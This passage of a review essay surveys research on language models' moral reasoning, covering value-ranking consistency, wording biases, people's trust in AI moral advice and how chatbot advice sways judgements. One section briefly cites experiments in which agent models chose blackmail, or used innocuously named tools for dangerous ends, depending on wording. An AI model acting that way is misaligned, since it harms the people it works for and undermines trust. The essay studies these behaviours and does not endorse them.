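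Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote a better checklist than Gemini 2.5 Pro by this measure, although its essays were much worse. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that small models already know most of the relevant considerations, and that later training affects how well they use them. Another possible explanation is that sensible, general points will match most of what a philosopher writes about almost any dilemma.

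Either way, the daughter will read the essay, not the checklist. If a model can identify her father's earlier refusal as relevant but leaves it out of its reply, that ability helps her only if she asks. Zhu and Lazar limit their conclusion to structured dilemmas and say a model could do well on these but still fail when it has to find out for itself what matters.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

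A model may identify every relevant consideration and still give an answer that depends on something irrelevant. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found two such biases in chat models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. They first compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models' answers were more altruistic than people's. But when following a moral rule conflicted with producing the best outcome, the models' answers favoured inaction more strongly than people's did.

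This preference, known as omission bias, could be a reasonable moral view. The other bias is harder to defend. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, but people did not. Suppose the daughter asks, "Should I move my father into a care home?" and the model answers no. It might also have answered no to "Should I keep my father at home?", which would be the opposite advice.

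Asking both questions lets a researcher separate the two biases. If a model says yes to moving him in 20% of runs and yes to keeping him at home in 40%, it recommends the move 20% of the time under the first wording and 60% under the second. The 40% average suggests a mild preference for leaving things as they are. The 40-point gap between the wordings comes from the model's tendency to say no.

Cheung and her co-authors found the same biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. They compared versions of a model before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot, and traced the biases to that training. Developers might therefore be able to remove them. More recent tests have varied other features of the wording, so they don't show whether the latest models still have these biases.

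*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models have a stable ranking of moral values. It starts from the requirement that such a ranking be transitive. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, it should judge cruelty worse than disrespect. If it judges disrespect worse than cruelty instead, its judgements form a circle and no ranking can explain them.

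Researchers gave GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven kinds of violation, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and came in six sets, from more to less severe. Each model saw every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all.

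In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's favoured answers fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to favour the higher-ranked violation at least 90% of the time in every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the easier test in 10 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in 6. The researchers also checked whether models were switching between several consistent rankings, as a model that represents several moral outlooks might, but only 13 sets fitted that pattern.

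Passing 36 out of 60 is far better than chance, although Wasson and colleagues stress how often the models failed. Seven violations make 21 pairs, so there are $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million, ways to choose a winner in every pair. Only $7! = 5{,}040$ of these form a ranking, so a model that chose each winner at random would pass about once in 416 attempts.

However, a model could pass the test without moral judgement. A model that tended to pick whichever option came first could also produce a tidy ranking if the pairs followed a regular order. Reversing the order would then reverse the ranking, and something like this happened in some cases. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, showing the same pairs in the opposite order changed the ranking or how the model failed to produce one. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations, but ranked it second from last when the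 order was reversed.

Averaging can hide this instability. Suppose a model judges three wrongs, A, B and C, in two sets of questions. The entries show how often it calls the first wrong worse than the other:

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In Set 1 the model ranks the options in a circle, with A above B, B above C, and C above A. Set 2 contains a circle in the opposite direction. But the averages put A above B, B above C, and A above C, which is a fully consistent ranking that the model followed in neither set. Wasson and her co-authors found the same effect of averaging in their data. After averaging, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same sensible moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Much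 research describing the values of LLMs relies on such averages.

The test may overstate the models' instability, because the researchers turned off each model's reasoning mode and took its choice from the probabilities it gave to the first piece of text in its answer. They note that models sometimes reach different conclusions when they can think at length before answering. People who ask a chatbot for advice normally get a longer, reasoned answer, so repeating the test with reasoning turned on would show how much of this instability they are likely to see.

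### Would people pass?

Wasson and her co-authors point out that changing the order or framing of a moral choice can reverse people's judgements too. Other researchers have found that human moral judgements are transitive, but they had to combine repeated answers to estimate what each person tended to choose. Combining answers can create a ranking that the individual answers didn't follow, so the comparison with models may favour people.

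In their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues also collected answers from 12 professional philosophers and used the best one for each story. The judges did not rate these answers significantly higher than those of ordinary people on any of the five parts. Philosophers may be no better than other people at everyday moral problems. Or the judges, who were not philosophers, may have failed to recognise the philosophers' expertise, in which case they could also have missed mistakes in the models' answers.

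MoReBench leaves a similar gap, because nobody gave human philosophers the essay task and marked their essays against other philosophers' checklists. Human essays might well score 70 too, so Zhu and Lazar say we can't tell whether the models' scores are above or below human level.

People are also difficult to test in the same way. A model starts afresh each time, so a researcher can show it five versions of one dilemma without the earlier ones affecting its answer. A person would remember her earlier answers and try to be consistent. Researchers would have to show each version to a different group and compare the groups, which measures how wording affects people on average but not how consistent any one person is.

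If people did fail these tests, the models' verdicts would be no more reliable, but as with the income tax questions, the daughter would have less reason to prefer her own judgement. She still knows her father, though, and can talk to him.

### Stated views and conduct

Models' moral statements don't always agree with one another. Kierans and colleagues describe a study by Nunes and co-authors that gave models two questionnaires, one asking how much they cared about general values and the other asking them to judge particular wrongs. The models were consistent within each questionnaire, but the values they endorsed in one conflicted with their judgements in the other. Wasson and colleagues cite another study in which the values that models reported did not predict their later judgements. These inconsistencies matter because people increasingly let models send messages, make purchases and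 run software for them. A user who has had thoughtful moral answers from a model may assume that it would also act well, but that depends on a connection between what the model says and what it does.

These studies compare statements with other statements. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, instead tested what models do in simulated jobs. In one job, the model monitors a chemical plant and discovers a leak. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will lead to a harmful spill, so it has to decide whether to enter a code that stops the leak. In the others, it decides whether to recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and whether to answer a question about a bank's use of personal data or just send a link.

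The researchers did not assume that either choice was right. They wrote five versions of each story that differed only in wording, and combined each with five levels of seriousness. For example, a leak might stay contained or poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. A model could reasonably intervene at every level, at none, or only above a certain level of harm. But it should not intervene for a small leak, hold back for a larger one, and intervene again for the largest. The researchers also added cases in which everyone involved agreed on one option, so choosing the other would be a clear mistake.

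Each of nine leading models made 10,500 decisions. None behaved coherently across all three jobs, and doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another. In the most extreme case, changing only the wording produced a 99-percentage-point difference in how often a model took the action.

That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how unstable the models usually were. In the main dilemmas, both options were also defensible, and small influences are most likely to tip a decision when the reasons on each side are about equally strong. A human employee might hesitate over these dilemmas too, but a sensible one would not stop the leak almost every time after reading one description and almost never after reading another with the same facts.

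Libert and colleagues did not ask the models for their moral views on these cases, so they did not directly measure the gap between views and conduct. Still, a shift that large limits how well any stated view could predict conduct. If a model says it would stop the leak, but does so almost every time under one wording and almost never under another, its statement is wrong about the second. To measure the gap, researchers could ask a model in conversation what an agent should do, then give it the agent's job with the same facts and see whether it does what it said. They would need to repeat both steps with several wordings, because the model's stated view might change as well.

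Non-moral features of an agent's situation can affect its behaviour more than moral ones. Libert and his co-authors cite an experiment on whether models would use blackmail, in which calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name changed its behaviour more than removing the conflict between its goals did. They also cite research in which giving software tools harmless-sounding names made models more likely to use them for dangerous purposes. A questionnaire about blackmail or weapons would not reveal either effect.

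Developers therefore have to test conduct separately. Similarly, a careful answer about her father's wishes may help the daughter think, but it gives her little idea of what the model would do if she let it write to the care home for her.

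## How people rate moral advice from AI

The daughter who asks about the care home will read one answer and form an impression of it, without testing whether the chatbot's verdict holds when the details of her case change. Psychologists study such impressions by asking people to score moral advice or pick the better of two pieces. In a blind rating, participants aren't told who wrote the advice, so they can judge only the text. In a labelled rating, they are told whether it came from a human or an AI, so their scores also reflect what they think of the source.

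People who give either kind of rating aren't relying on the advice, since they have usually read about a stranger's problem and the score doesn't affect their own lives. Ratings also can't show that the advice is sound. Developers train chat models on such ratings, so a high score in a blind comparison partly reflects training to earn high ratings.

### The moral Turing test

A computer passes the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if people who question it can't tell its replies from a human's. In 2000, Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested a moral version, in which the conversation is about right and wrong. A machine could fail this test by giving better answers than people do, so they added a comparative version, in which judges say whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

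Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tested both ideas on an LLM. A sample of 299 people, chosen to resemble the US adult population, completed the survey, and 286 passed the attention checks. Each read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action was or wasn't wrong. Five of the actions were moral offences, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five broke a convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. In each pair, one passage was by an undergraduate in an introductory philosophy course and the other was by GPT-4. The researchers picked the best of the answers written by 68 students but used GPT-4's first attempt each time.

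Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a machine had written any of them, and only seven guessed it. On each of ten questions, such as which writer was more trustworthy, they could choose either passage or neither. The researchers scored each person from −10 (always chose GPT-4) to +10 (always chose the student). The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and for agreement with the passage, and −1 for trustworthiness, virtue and fairness. There was no significant difference on compassion, emotion or bias.

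GPT-4 passed the comparative test, but by a smaller margin than the headline result suggests. A median of −1 means that, across ten pairs, the typical participant judged GPT-4 more trustworthy only one more time than the student. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect overall, but their statistic mostly measures how consistently participants favoured GPT-4 rather than by how much.

The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked them to identify it. Eighty percent of participants were right more than half the time, although the researchers had expected them to do no better than chance. The share who correctly identified GPT-4's passage ranged from 58% to 82% across the ten pairs. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's passages by their quality, since they had already rated them as better reasoned.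 When asked what differed between the passages, though, 70% of participants mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324.

Another result counts slightly against the idea that people recognised GPT-4's passages by their quality. GPT-4's lead in quality was larger on moral offences, but people were slightly better at spotting its passages about conventions. If they had been relying on quality, we would expect them to do better on the moral offences. The difference in accuracy was only about three percentage points, so this is weak evidence.

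Aharoni and colleagues worry that people who find an AI more virtuous and trustworthy might accept its advice uncritically. Their own survey answers give some reason to doubt this. Participants rated how willing they would be to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice, and averaged 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "somewhat".

### Against a professional ethicist

A few sentences written by undergraduates for a survey are a weak comparison for AI advice. Later researchers used *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. Dillion and co-authors (2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from a representative sample of people and with Appiah's. Raters who didn't know the source preferred GPT-4o's advice to both and rated it higher on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness.

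Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out some weaknesses in this result. The raters were lay people, who might miss a subtle flaw in an argument. GPT-4o may also have seen some of the columns in training, because its training data covers part of the period when they were published. And since the raters didn't know where the advice came from, their ratings don't show how people would respond to advice they knew came from a chatbot.

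Their own first study, which they ran in autumn 2023, dealt with the first two problems. They used twenty dilemmas the column had published after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style, so that the comparison would depend less on how each writer sounded. They recruited 187 raters: 100 people from an online survey platform, 69 business students at the Wharton School, and 18 ethics experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), one of whom never responded.

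Some raters saw one piece of advice at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. The two sources did about equally well. The best estimate put GPT-4 ahead by 0.11 points, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 in GPT-4's. Other raters saw both pieces side by side and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's in 57% of cases:

| Raters | Chose GPT-4's advice |
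|---|---|
| Online participants | 59.6% |
| Experts in ethics | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |

Only the online participants' preference was statistically significant. The experts' figure is the most interesting because they are best placed to notice bad reasoning, but it comes from eleven people. Its confidence interval runs from a typical expert choosing GPT-4's advice about a third of the time to three quarters of the time. This rules out experts nearly always preferring Appiah's advice, but it doesn't show that they find GPT-4's advice as good as his.

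In Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Christian Terwiesch said he stopped reading Appiah's column after running the experiment. He said Appiah's own explanation was that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average" through its broad training. This seems plausible as an explanation of the ratings, since most readers will find advice sensible if it is close to what they already think. But an average can be wrong, and a columnist may be most useful when he tells readers something they don't already believe.

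### When readers know the source

The second study by Meincke and colleagues tested what happens when people know which advice came from a machine. They randomly divided 642 online participants into three groups and showed each person five of the same twenty dilemmas:

| What participants saw | What they chose | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | The source they would prefer to get advice from | 27.4% |
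| Both pieces of advice, with sources | The more useful advice | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without sources | The more useful advice | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people's aversion to AI advice shrinks once they see how good it is. The rise from 27% to 47% fits that, but the two groups answered different questions. The first group said whom they would rather hear from, while the second judged which text was more useful. The daughter could think a chatbot's answer more useful than her priest's and still prefer to talk to the priest. The researchers acknowledge that the new wording may explain some of the rise. To find out how much, they would need to ask both groups the same question.

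The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the seven-point gap between them measures the effect of the label. That effect is fairly small, and people who saw the label still chose the AI's advice almost half the time.

Participants in these two groups also scored each piece of advice from 1 to 7. The study's estimates imply that the AI's advice averaged 5.05 and the expert's 4.94 when the sources were hidden. When the sources were shown, the AI's average fell to 4.90 and the expert's rose to 5.18. The labels may therefore have helped the expert more than they hurt the AI, which would make "algorithm aversion", the usual name for this effect, slightly misleading. This interpretation is tentative because the changes are small and the analysis was exploratory.

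On four of the twenty dilemmas, people who read the AI's advice liked the AI less than the first group, who had read none. These tended to be less emotional problems, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while the AI's answer was more abstract. People seem to want a verdict at least sometimes, which matters for any attempt to make chatbots less directive.

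Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people consider the arguments before learning that a machine wrote some of them, though they warn that this raises questions about manipulation. The suggestion makes sense if people trust AI advice too little. But the study can't establish whether the advice deserves more trust, because it measured how useful the advice seemed to readers, who judged the substance and the writing together.

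### Distrust of artificial advisors

Other researchers keep the advice the same and change only the advisor. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people in Britain. In the first, 1,008 participants read dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. In one dilemma, a parent hiding from soldiers must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep the soldiers from finding the group. Participants then read a recommendation and a short justification from either a human expert or an AI advisor. Utilitarian advisors appealed to the greater good, and the others said that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. The human and AI versions used the same justifications.

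People trusted the AI less than the human, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice. The second study, with 1,030 people, found the same pattern. The gap in trust was modest, with a standardised coefficient of 0.29.

People also trusted utilitarian advisors less, whether human or AI, when the dilemma required killing someone as a means to save others. Agreement with the advisor strongly predicted trust throughout, which partly explains this result. But people still trusted utilitarian advisors somewhat less when the researchers controlled for agreement.

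The second study included a case closer to the daughter's. A woman has planned to spend a week building houses for charity, but her mother is stuck at home after an operation and feeling lonely. People again trusted the advisor less for recommending that she build the houses, the option that served the greater good. But this time the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for agreement with the advice. People seem to have distrusted the advice because they thought it was wrong, not because of what it suggested about the advisor's character.

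Myers and Everett also asked whether people expected to agree with the advisor about a different moral problem in future. Agreeing with a human's advice raised that expectation more than agreeing with an AI's did. People apparently saw good advice from the AI as more of a fluke. It is sensible to be wary of a system whose verdicts can change with the wording of a question, but nothing in the study shows that participants had this in mind.

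The last experiment is harder to explain as sensible caution. In it, 377 people received the verdicts of four unlabelled advisors on three versions of a dilemma, in which an employee can stop a bomb from killing five others only by killing a colleague. One version changed only the employee's sex, and another raised the number of people at risk to about 1,000. One advisor always approved of the killing, one never did, one approved only when 1,000 lives were at stake, and one approved only when the employee was a woman.

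People rightly trusted the last advisor least. But they placed more trust in the advisor who never approved than in the one who responded to the number of lives, although they agreed with the two about equally. Tests of moral competence check models for this sensitivity to the number of lives, but here it lowered people's trust in the advisor.

Participants also guessed which advisor was an AI, and 48.5% picked the one who always approved of the killing. The expectation that an AI would approve may be out of date, since Cheung and her co-authors found omission bias in chat models.

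*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian.

### Preferring the advice and distrusting the advisor

These findings are compatible because the experiments measure different things. In a blind comparison, the texts differ and readers don't know the sources, so the AI can win by writing a better answer. Myers and Everett used the same words for both advisors, so any difference had to come from the label. A reader can prefer the AI's text but also rate it lower because an AI wrote it. Her choice depends on which effect is larger, and in the labelled comparison with Appiah they nearly cancelled out.

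Trust in an advisor also includes expectations about future answers. A person may find one reply excellent and still doubt that the next will be as good. This doubt matters to someone deciding whether to keep consulting a chatbot, but a person rating a single text can ignore it.

Even if people trust advice labelled as coming from a chatbot less than advice from a human expert, they may still trust it more than its reliability warrants. Lower trust also doesn't guarantee less influence, since Wolff found that moral advice from an AI and from a human swayed people's choices about equally.

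The daughter's situation also differs from all of these experiments. She knows she is talking to a machine, she has no columnist's answer to compare with its reply, and she chose to ask. People who take their problems to a chatbot probably distrust it less than the average survey participant does. They also read answers to their own questions, which may seem more useful than advice written for a stranger.

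### What leads people to credit a machine with morality

A chatbot that handles a tax question and a legal letter well may seem likely to have good moral judgement too. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) explain why this inference would be risky, drawing on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goals. On this view, you can't judge whether a machine's goals are good from how well it achieves them.

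Some philosophers disagree. If there are moral facts, a more intelligent agent might be better at discovering them, and some think that anyone who recognises a moral reason is thereby motivated to act on it. Myers and Everett don't need to settle this dispute, because the inference is risky while the answer is uncertain.

They grant that more capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, but attribute this largely to developers' work on safety training. Someone who trusts a model because it is clever may therefore be roughly right for the wrong reason. She would have no warning if she switched to an equally clever model that never had this training or had it removed.

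A survey of 758 people, mostly Malaysian students, offers some evidence that people link the two. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine consulting chatbots such as ChatGPT about personal dilemmas, including abortion and conflicts between religion and private life. Participants then rated how intelligent, likeable, human-like and alive the chatbots seemed. They also rated two parts of perceived moral agency: whether the chatbots act on their own intentions (agency) and whether they can tell right from wrong (morality).

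Participants who rated chatbots as more intelligent or more likeable also rated them as more moral, with standardised coefficients of 0.20 and 0.21. Neither rating was associated with seeing them as independent agents. The pattern was different for seeming human-like or alive. Participants who found chatbots more alive also rated them higher on agency (0.33), and those who rated them higher on agency rated them as more moral (0.28). Multiplying these two coefficients gives an indirect link of about 0.09 between seeming alive and seeming moral. There was no significant direct link.

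Liew and colleagues measured everything in one questionnaire at one time, so their results can't show whether these links are causal. Someone who is enthusiastic about chatbots may give them high marks for everything. Participants also rated chatbots in general, without reading any advice. If the links are causal, making a chatbot seem less like a person would not be enough to stop people crediting it with moral judgement, because they could still do so if it seemed clever and pleasant.

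The survey provides little evidence about polished writing in particular. The researchers dropped the statements about communicating in a human-like manner and communicating "smoothly and elegantly" from their measure of human-likeness because they fitted poorly with the rest. An experiment described in PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* examined style more directly. Participants read a dilemma and a chatbot's pre-written reply, then rated the chatbot's moral agency and trustworthiness. One of the researchers said they were surprised that conversational style alone did not strongly affect how much moral agency people saw in the chatbot.

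## What happens to people's moral judgements after AI advice

Several groups have tested whether a chatbot's advice changes people's moral judgements, and they found that it does. It is harder to establish whether people are persuaded by the reasons or defer to the recommendation.

### Opposite advice on the trolley problem

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They started a new conversation each time and varied the wording of the question. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then tested these answers on other people, as they report in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023).

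In one experiment, 1,851 US residents recruited online each received a version of the trolley problem with a screenshot of one answer. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger off a bridge onto the track. Most people normally approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger. Some participants learned that the answer came from ChatGPT, while others saw the same text attributed to a "moral advisor".

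In both versions, people who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, most people agreed with whichever argument they had read. The advice influenced people even when they were told it came from ChatGPT. Advice attributed to a moral advisor had somewhat more influence in the bridge version, so the ChatGPT label may have weakened the advice a little, although the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

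Krügel and his co-authors analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could later say correctly who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this in advance, and it makes sense for studying people who took the advice in. But it probably leaves out many who paid little attention to the advice, so the average effect on everyone who sees such an answer may be smaller. The two kinds of advice led to different judgements, but because everyone received advice, the experiment doesn't show how far either kind moved people from what they would have thought alone.

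When the researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% said yes. They could all be right if the advice changed the minds of only the other 20%. Better evidence that people underestimated its influence comes from what they said they would have judged on their own. Because the researchers had assigned the advice at random, these answers should have been about the same in every group. Instead, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway, so at least some of them had adopted ChatGPT's position and taken it for their own.

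Fewer participants (67%) thought that other people would have made the same judgement without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that the study did not report how well participants understood the way ChatGPT produces its answers. The label described ChatGPT as a chatbot that uses deep learning to talk like a human. Telling participants that it had also argued the opposite would have been much more informative, and might well have led them to give its answer less weight.

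*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. A consistent leaning like this could shift overall opinion more than random advice, whose effects largely cancel out.

Later experiments found similar influence on other questions, but with limits. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice affected decisions, including some unrelated to morality, about as much as an expert's did. It had less effect on decisions that rested on negative emotions, and none when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. Wolff asked people to decide, gave them advice and asked them to decide again. People were much less likely to keep their first choice when the advice opposed it, and those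 who found the advice helpful were more likely to revise. That last result is only a correlation, and people may call advice helpful because it has already changed their minds.

### The same advice without an argument

In the 2023 experiment, every answer contained an argument, so readers could have been responding to ChatGPT's reasons. The same three researchers tested this in *Justification optional* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 1,269 people. Participants read a sacrificial dilemma and a recommendation, with or without a short ethical justification. The researchers again varied whether the advice came from a chatbot or a person.

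People were no more likely to accept advice when it came with reasons, whether they thought the advisor was a chatbot or a human. Krügel and his co-authors suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, so someone who has to choose between two terrible options may welcome any recommendation that settles the matter. On this account, chatbots worsen an existing problem because they can give a recommendation on almost any question.

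This would explain why the source and the reasons seemed to matter so little. It also fits Ikeda's finding that people with a stronger fear of making the wrong decision were more open to influence from both ChatGPT and experts, regardless of how much they trusted AI. But neither finding shows that participants were trying to escape the choice. Researchers could test this directly by adding a group whose recommendation openly comes from a coin toss. If people mainly want the question settled, the coin toss should influence them too, especially those who find the choice hardest.

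Another possibility is that the justifications were not very good. In their first paper, the researchers described ChatGPT's arguments as well phrased but not particularly deep. Shallow arguments would not do much to change the mind of a reader who weighs reasons carefully. The researchers also seem to have become more cautious. They titled a draft *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), but in the published title they claim only that the advice "can still influence" judgements.

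### The laptop promised to an uncle

Landes and colleagues designed three studies to find out whether people respond to the advisor, the recommendation or the reasons. They chose dilemmas that people might really take to a chatbot, rather than ones that hardly anyone faces, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one dilemma, a person agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online.

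In Study 1, 189 participants in Britain read six moral dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. Some participants received only altruistic advice, and others only self-interested advice. In one dilemma, the altruistic advice was to keep a promise to an uncle because it would strengthen trust between them. The self-interested advice was to sell online because the extra $100 could pay for future purchases and the uncle would probably understand. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the conditions attributed it to Frederick Shields, a fictitious advisor with a PhD in philosophy. Participants gave their judgements on a slider from −50 (the self-interested option) to +50 (the altruistic one).

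People who received self-interested advice gave answers about 13 points more self-interested than those who received altruistic advice. The philosopher's influence did not differ significantly from ChatGPT's. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, at 57.6 out of 100 to ChatGPT's 51.1. They also rated him as more trustworthy, but only when he gave altruistic advice.

The study is weak evidence that the two advisors were equally persuasive. The estimated difference between their effects was about 2 points, but a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 points on either side, so one advisor could have been far more persuasive than the other without the study detecting it. Krügel's group and Wolff found much the same with other dilemmas and participants, which makes the claim more credible.

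Study 2 tested whether people are more careful with an advisor that has already given them bad advice. Its 490 participants first answered either the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car. They then used "AdviceAI", which the researchers described as an experimental system that needed testing. It was really GPT-4o, instructed to give either very useful or useless advice. Participants asked it two questions of their own and read its reply to another dilemma.

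The useless version gave obviously bad advice. When someone asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share of a group project, it recommended a project anthem, daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to +50, and the useful version's advice at +38. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma, which participants answered a second time.

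The study's statistical model implies the following average changes, with positive numbers meaning a shift towards the altruistic option:

| AdviceAI's earlier replies | Change after altruistic advice | Change after self-interested advice | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 | 23.8 |
| Useless | +11.5 | −17.6 | 29.1 |

AdviceAI influenced people at least as much after giving them nonsense. The 5-point difference in the gaps could easily be chance, but this null result is more informative than the one in Study 1 because the confidence interval rules out a gap more than about 5 points wider for the useful version than for the useless one. Giving ridiculous answers therefore reduced AdviceAI's influence by at most about a fifth.

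This is surprising because people usually become wary of an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), an early version of the first trolley paper, cites evidence for this, although its authors doubted that users would notice ChatGPT's inconsistency. Participants in Study 2 showed in their ratings that they had noticed the problem, but noticing it didn't make them resist the next piece of advice. Their ratings of the useless version also rose from −33 to about 1 after a single sensible reply. They seem to have judged AdviceAI mainly by its latest reply. Since they thought they were testing a prototype, some may have assumed that it had started working properly.

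Study 3 varied the reasons given for the advice. All 663 participants encountered the useful version of AdviceAI and then received self-interested advice. One group saw the same arguments for selling online as in the earlier studies. Another saw only the recommendation, followed by a neutral description of the dilemma to make the text equally long. The third group read that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated at $200, that aliens look out for fair laptop sales, and that squirrels had predicted fame for the seller.

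| Advice to take the self-interested option | Average change in judgement |
|---|---|
| With the original arguments | about −10 |
| With no arguments | −7 |
| With absurd arguments | +7 |

Landes and colleagues do not report the figure of −10 directly, but it follows from the published averages. The three kinds of advice together accounted for about 10% of the variation in how much people changed their answers. Almost all of that came from the absurd arguments, which pushed people towards keeping the promise. The difference between the original arguments and no arguments was not statistically significant.

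Most people kept their original leaning after reading the advice. In the groups that received the original arguments or no arguments, the average answer fell from about 25 to 17 on a scale from −50 to +50, which still favoured the altruistic option.

### Does advice only have to seem good enough?

Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the advice, but not blindly. On their account, people check whether a reply contains anything obviously wrong. If it doesn't, they give the recommendation some weight without working out whether the reasons support it. The researchers compare this to glancing over code a chatbot has written to see if it looks likely to run. They think this may be acceptable for code but is a poor way to approach a moral question.

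This account predicts that a bare recommendation will sway people, that one with absurd reasons will not, and that an advisor's earlier mistakes will matter little if its latest reply looks fine. It also explains why participants' reports differed from their behaviour. They thought the original arguments gave AdviceAI's recommendation better support and reported rethinking their answers more after reading them, but those arguments did not move them detectably further than no arguments at all.

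The best estimate is that the original arguments moved people about 3 points more than the bare recommendation did. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point less to 7 points more. Adding arguments may therefore have made no difference, or, at the upper end of the interval, may have doubled the effect of the recommendation.

Study 3 also lacked a group that answered the dilemma twice without advice. People sometimes give a less extreme answer the second time, or become more practical after thinking about the money. If they would have moved 5 points towards selling online without advice, then the bare recommendation moved them only 2 points and the original arguments moved them 5, so most of the effect came from the arguments. If they would not have moved without advice, most of the effect came from the recommendation.

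In Study 2, self-interested advice shifted people more than altruistic advice did. This could reflect a general drift towards the self-interested option, but people who already favoured altruism also had less room to move further in that direction. The study therefore doesn't establish whether such a drift occurred.

Even when AdviceAI recommended an option without giving a reason, people may have thought about one. The neutral description repeated that the uncle would pay $200 and an online buyer $300, so anyone who read it could see the main argument for selling online. The recommendation may have prompted people to take that argument more seriously.

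The original arguments were also not especially good. In Study 1, people who received the self-interested advice rated it 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. One argument in the text about the laptop was that the uncle would probably understand, which is a convenient belief for someone about to break a promise. If such arguments add little, readers may have ignored them or assessed them correctly.

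People could reject the absurd arguments without any moral thought. Most bad moral advice from a chatbot will instead contain a plausible but flawed argument, or leave out a consideration on the other side. The account predicts that such advice will pass the check, but none of the three studies tested this directly.

A better test would use a reason that readers are likely to overlook. The dilemma could mention in passing that the uncle has already given away his old computer. One group would receive only a recommendation to keep the promise. A second would receive the same recommendation with a reminder about the computer, and a third would receive it with an irrelevant reminder. A fourth group would answer twice without advice. If only the reminder about the computer increased the recommendation's effect, people would be responding to reasons.

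The restriction to self-interested advice also matters. Someone who would like the extra $100 may need only permission to take it, which a bare recommendation provides, but might need an argument to give it up. Landes and colleagues chose self-interested advice because it had produced larger changes in Study 2, and they limited Studies 2 and 3 to dilemmas on which advice had clearly worked. In Study 1, ChatGPT's advice significantly changed judgements on only three of the six dilemmas. The later studies therefore probably overstate how much such advice changes people's judgements on an ordinary question.

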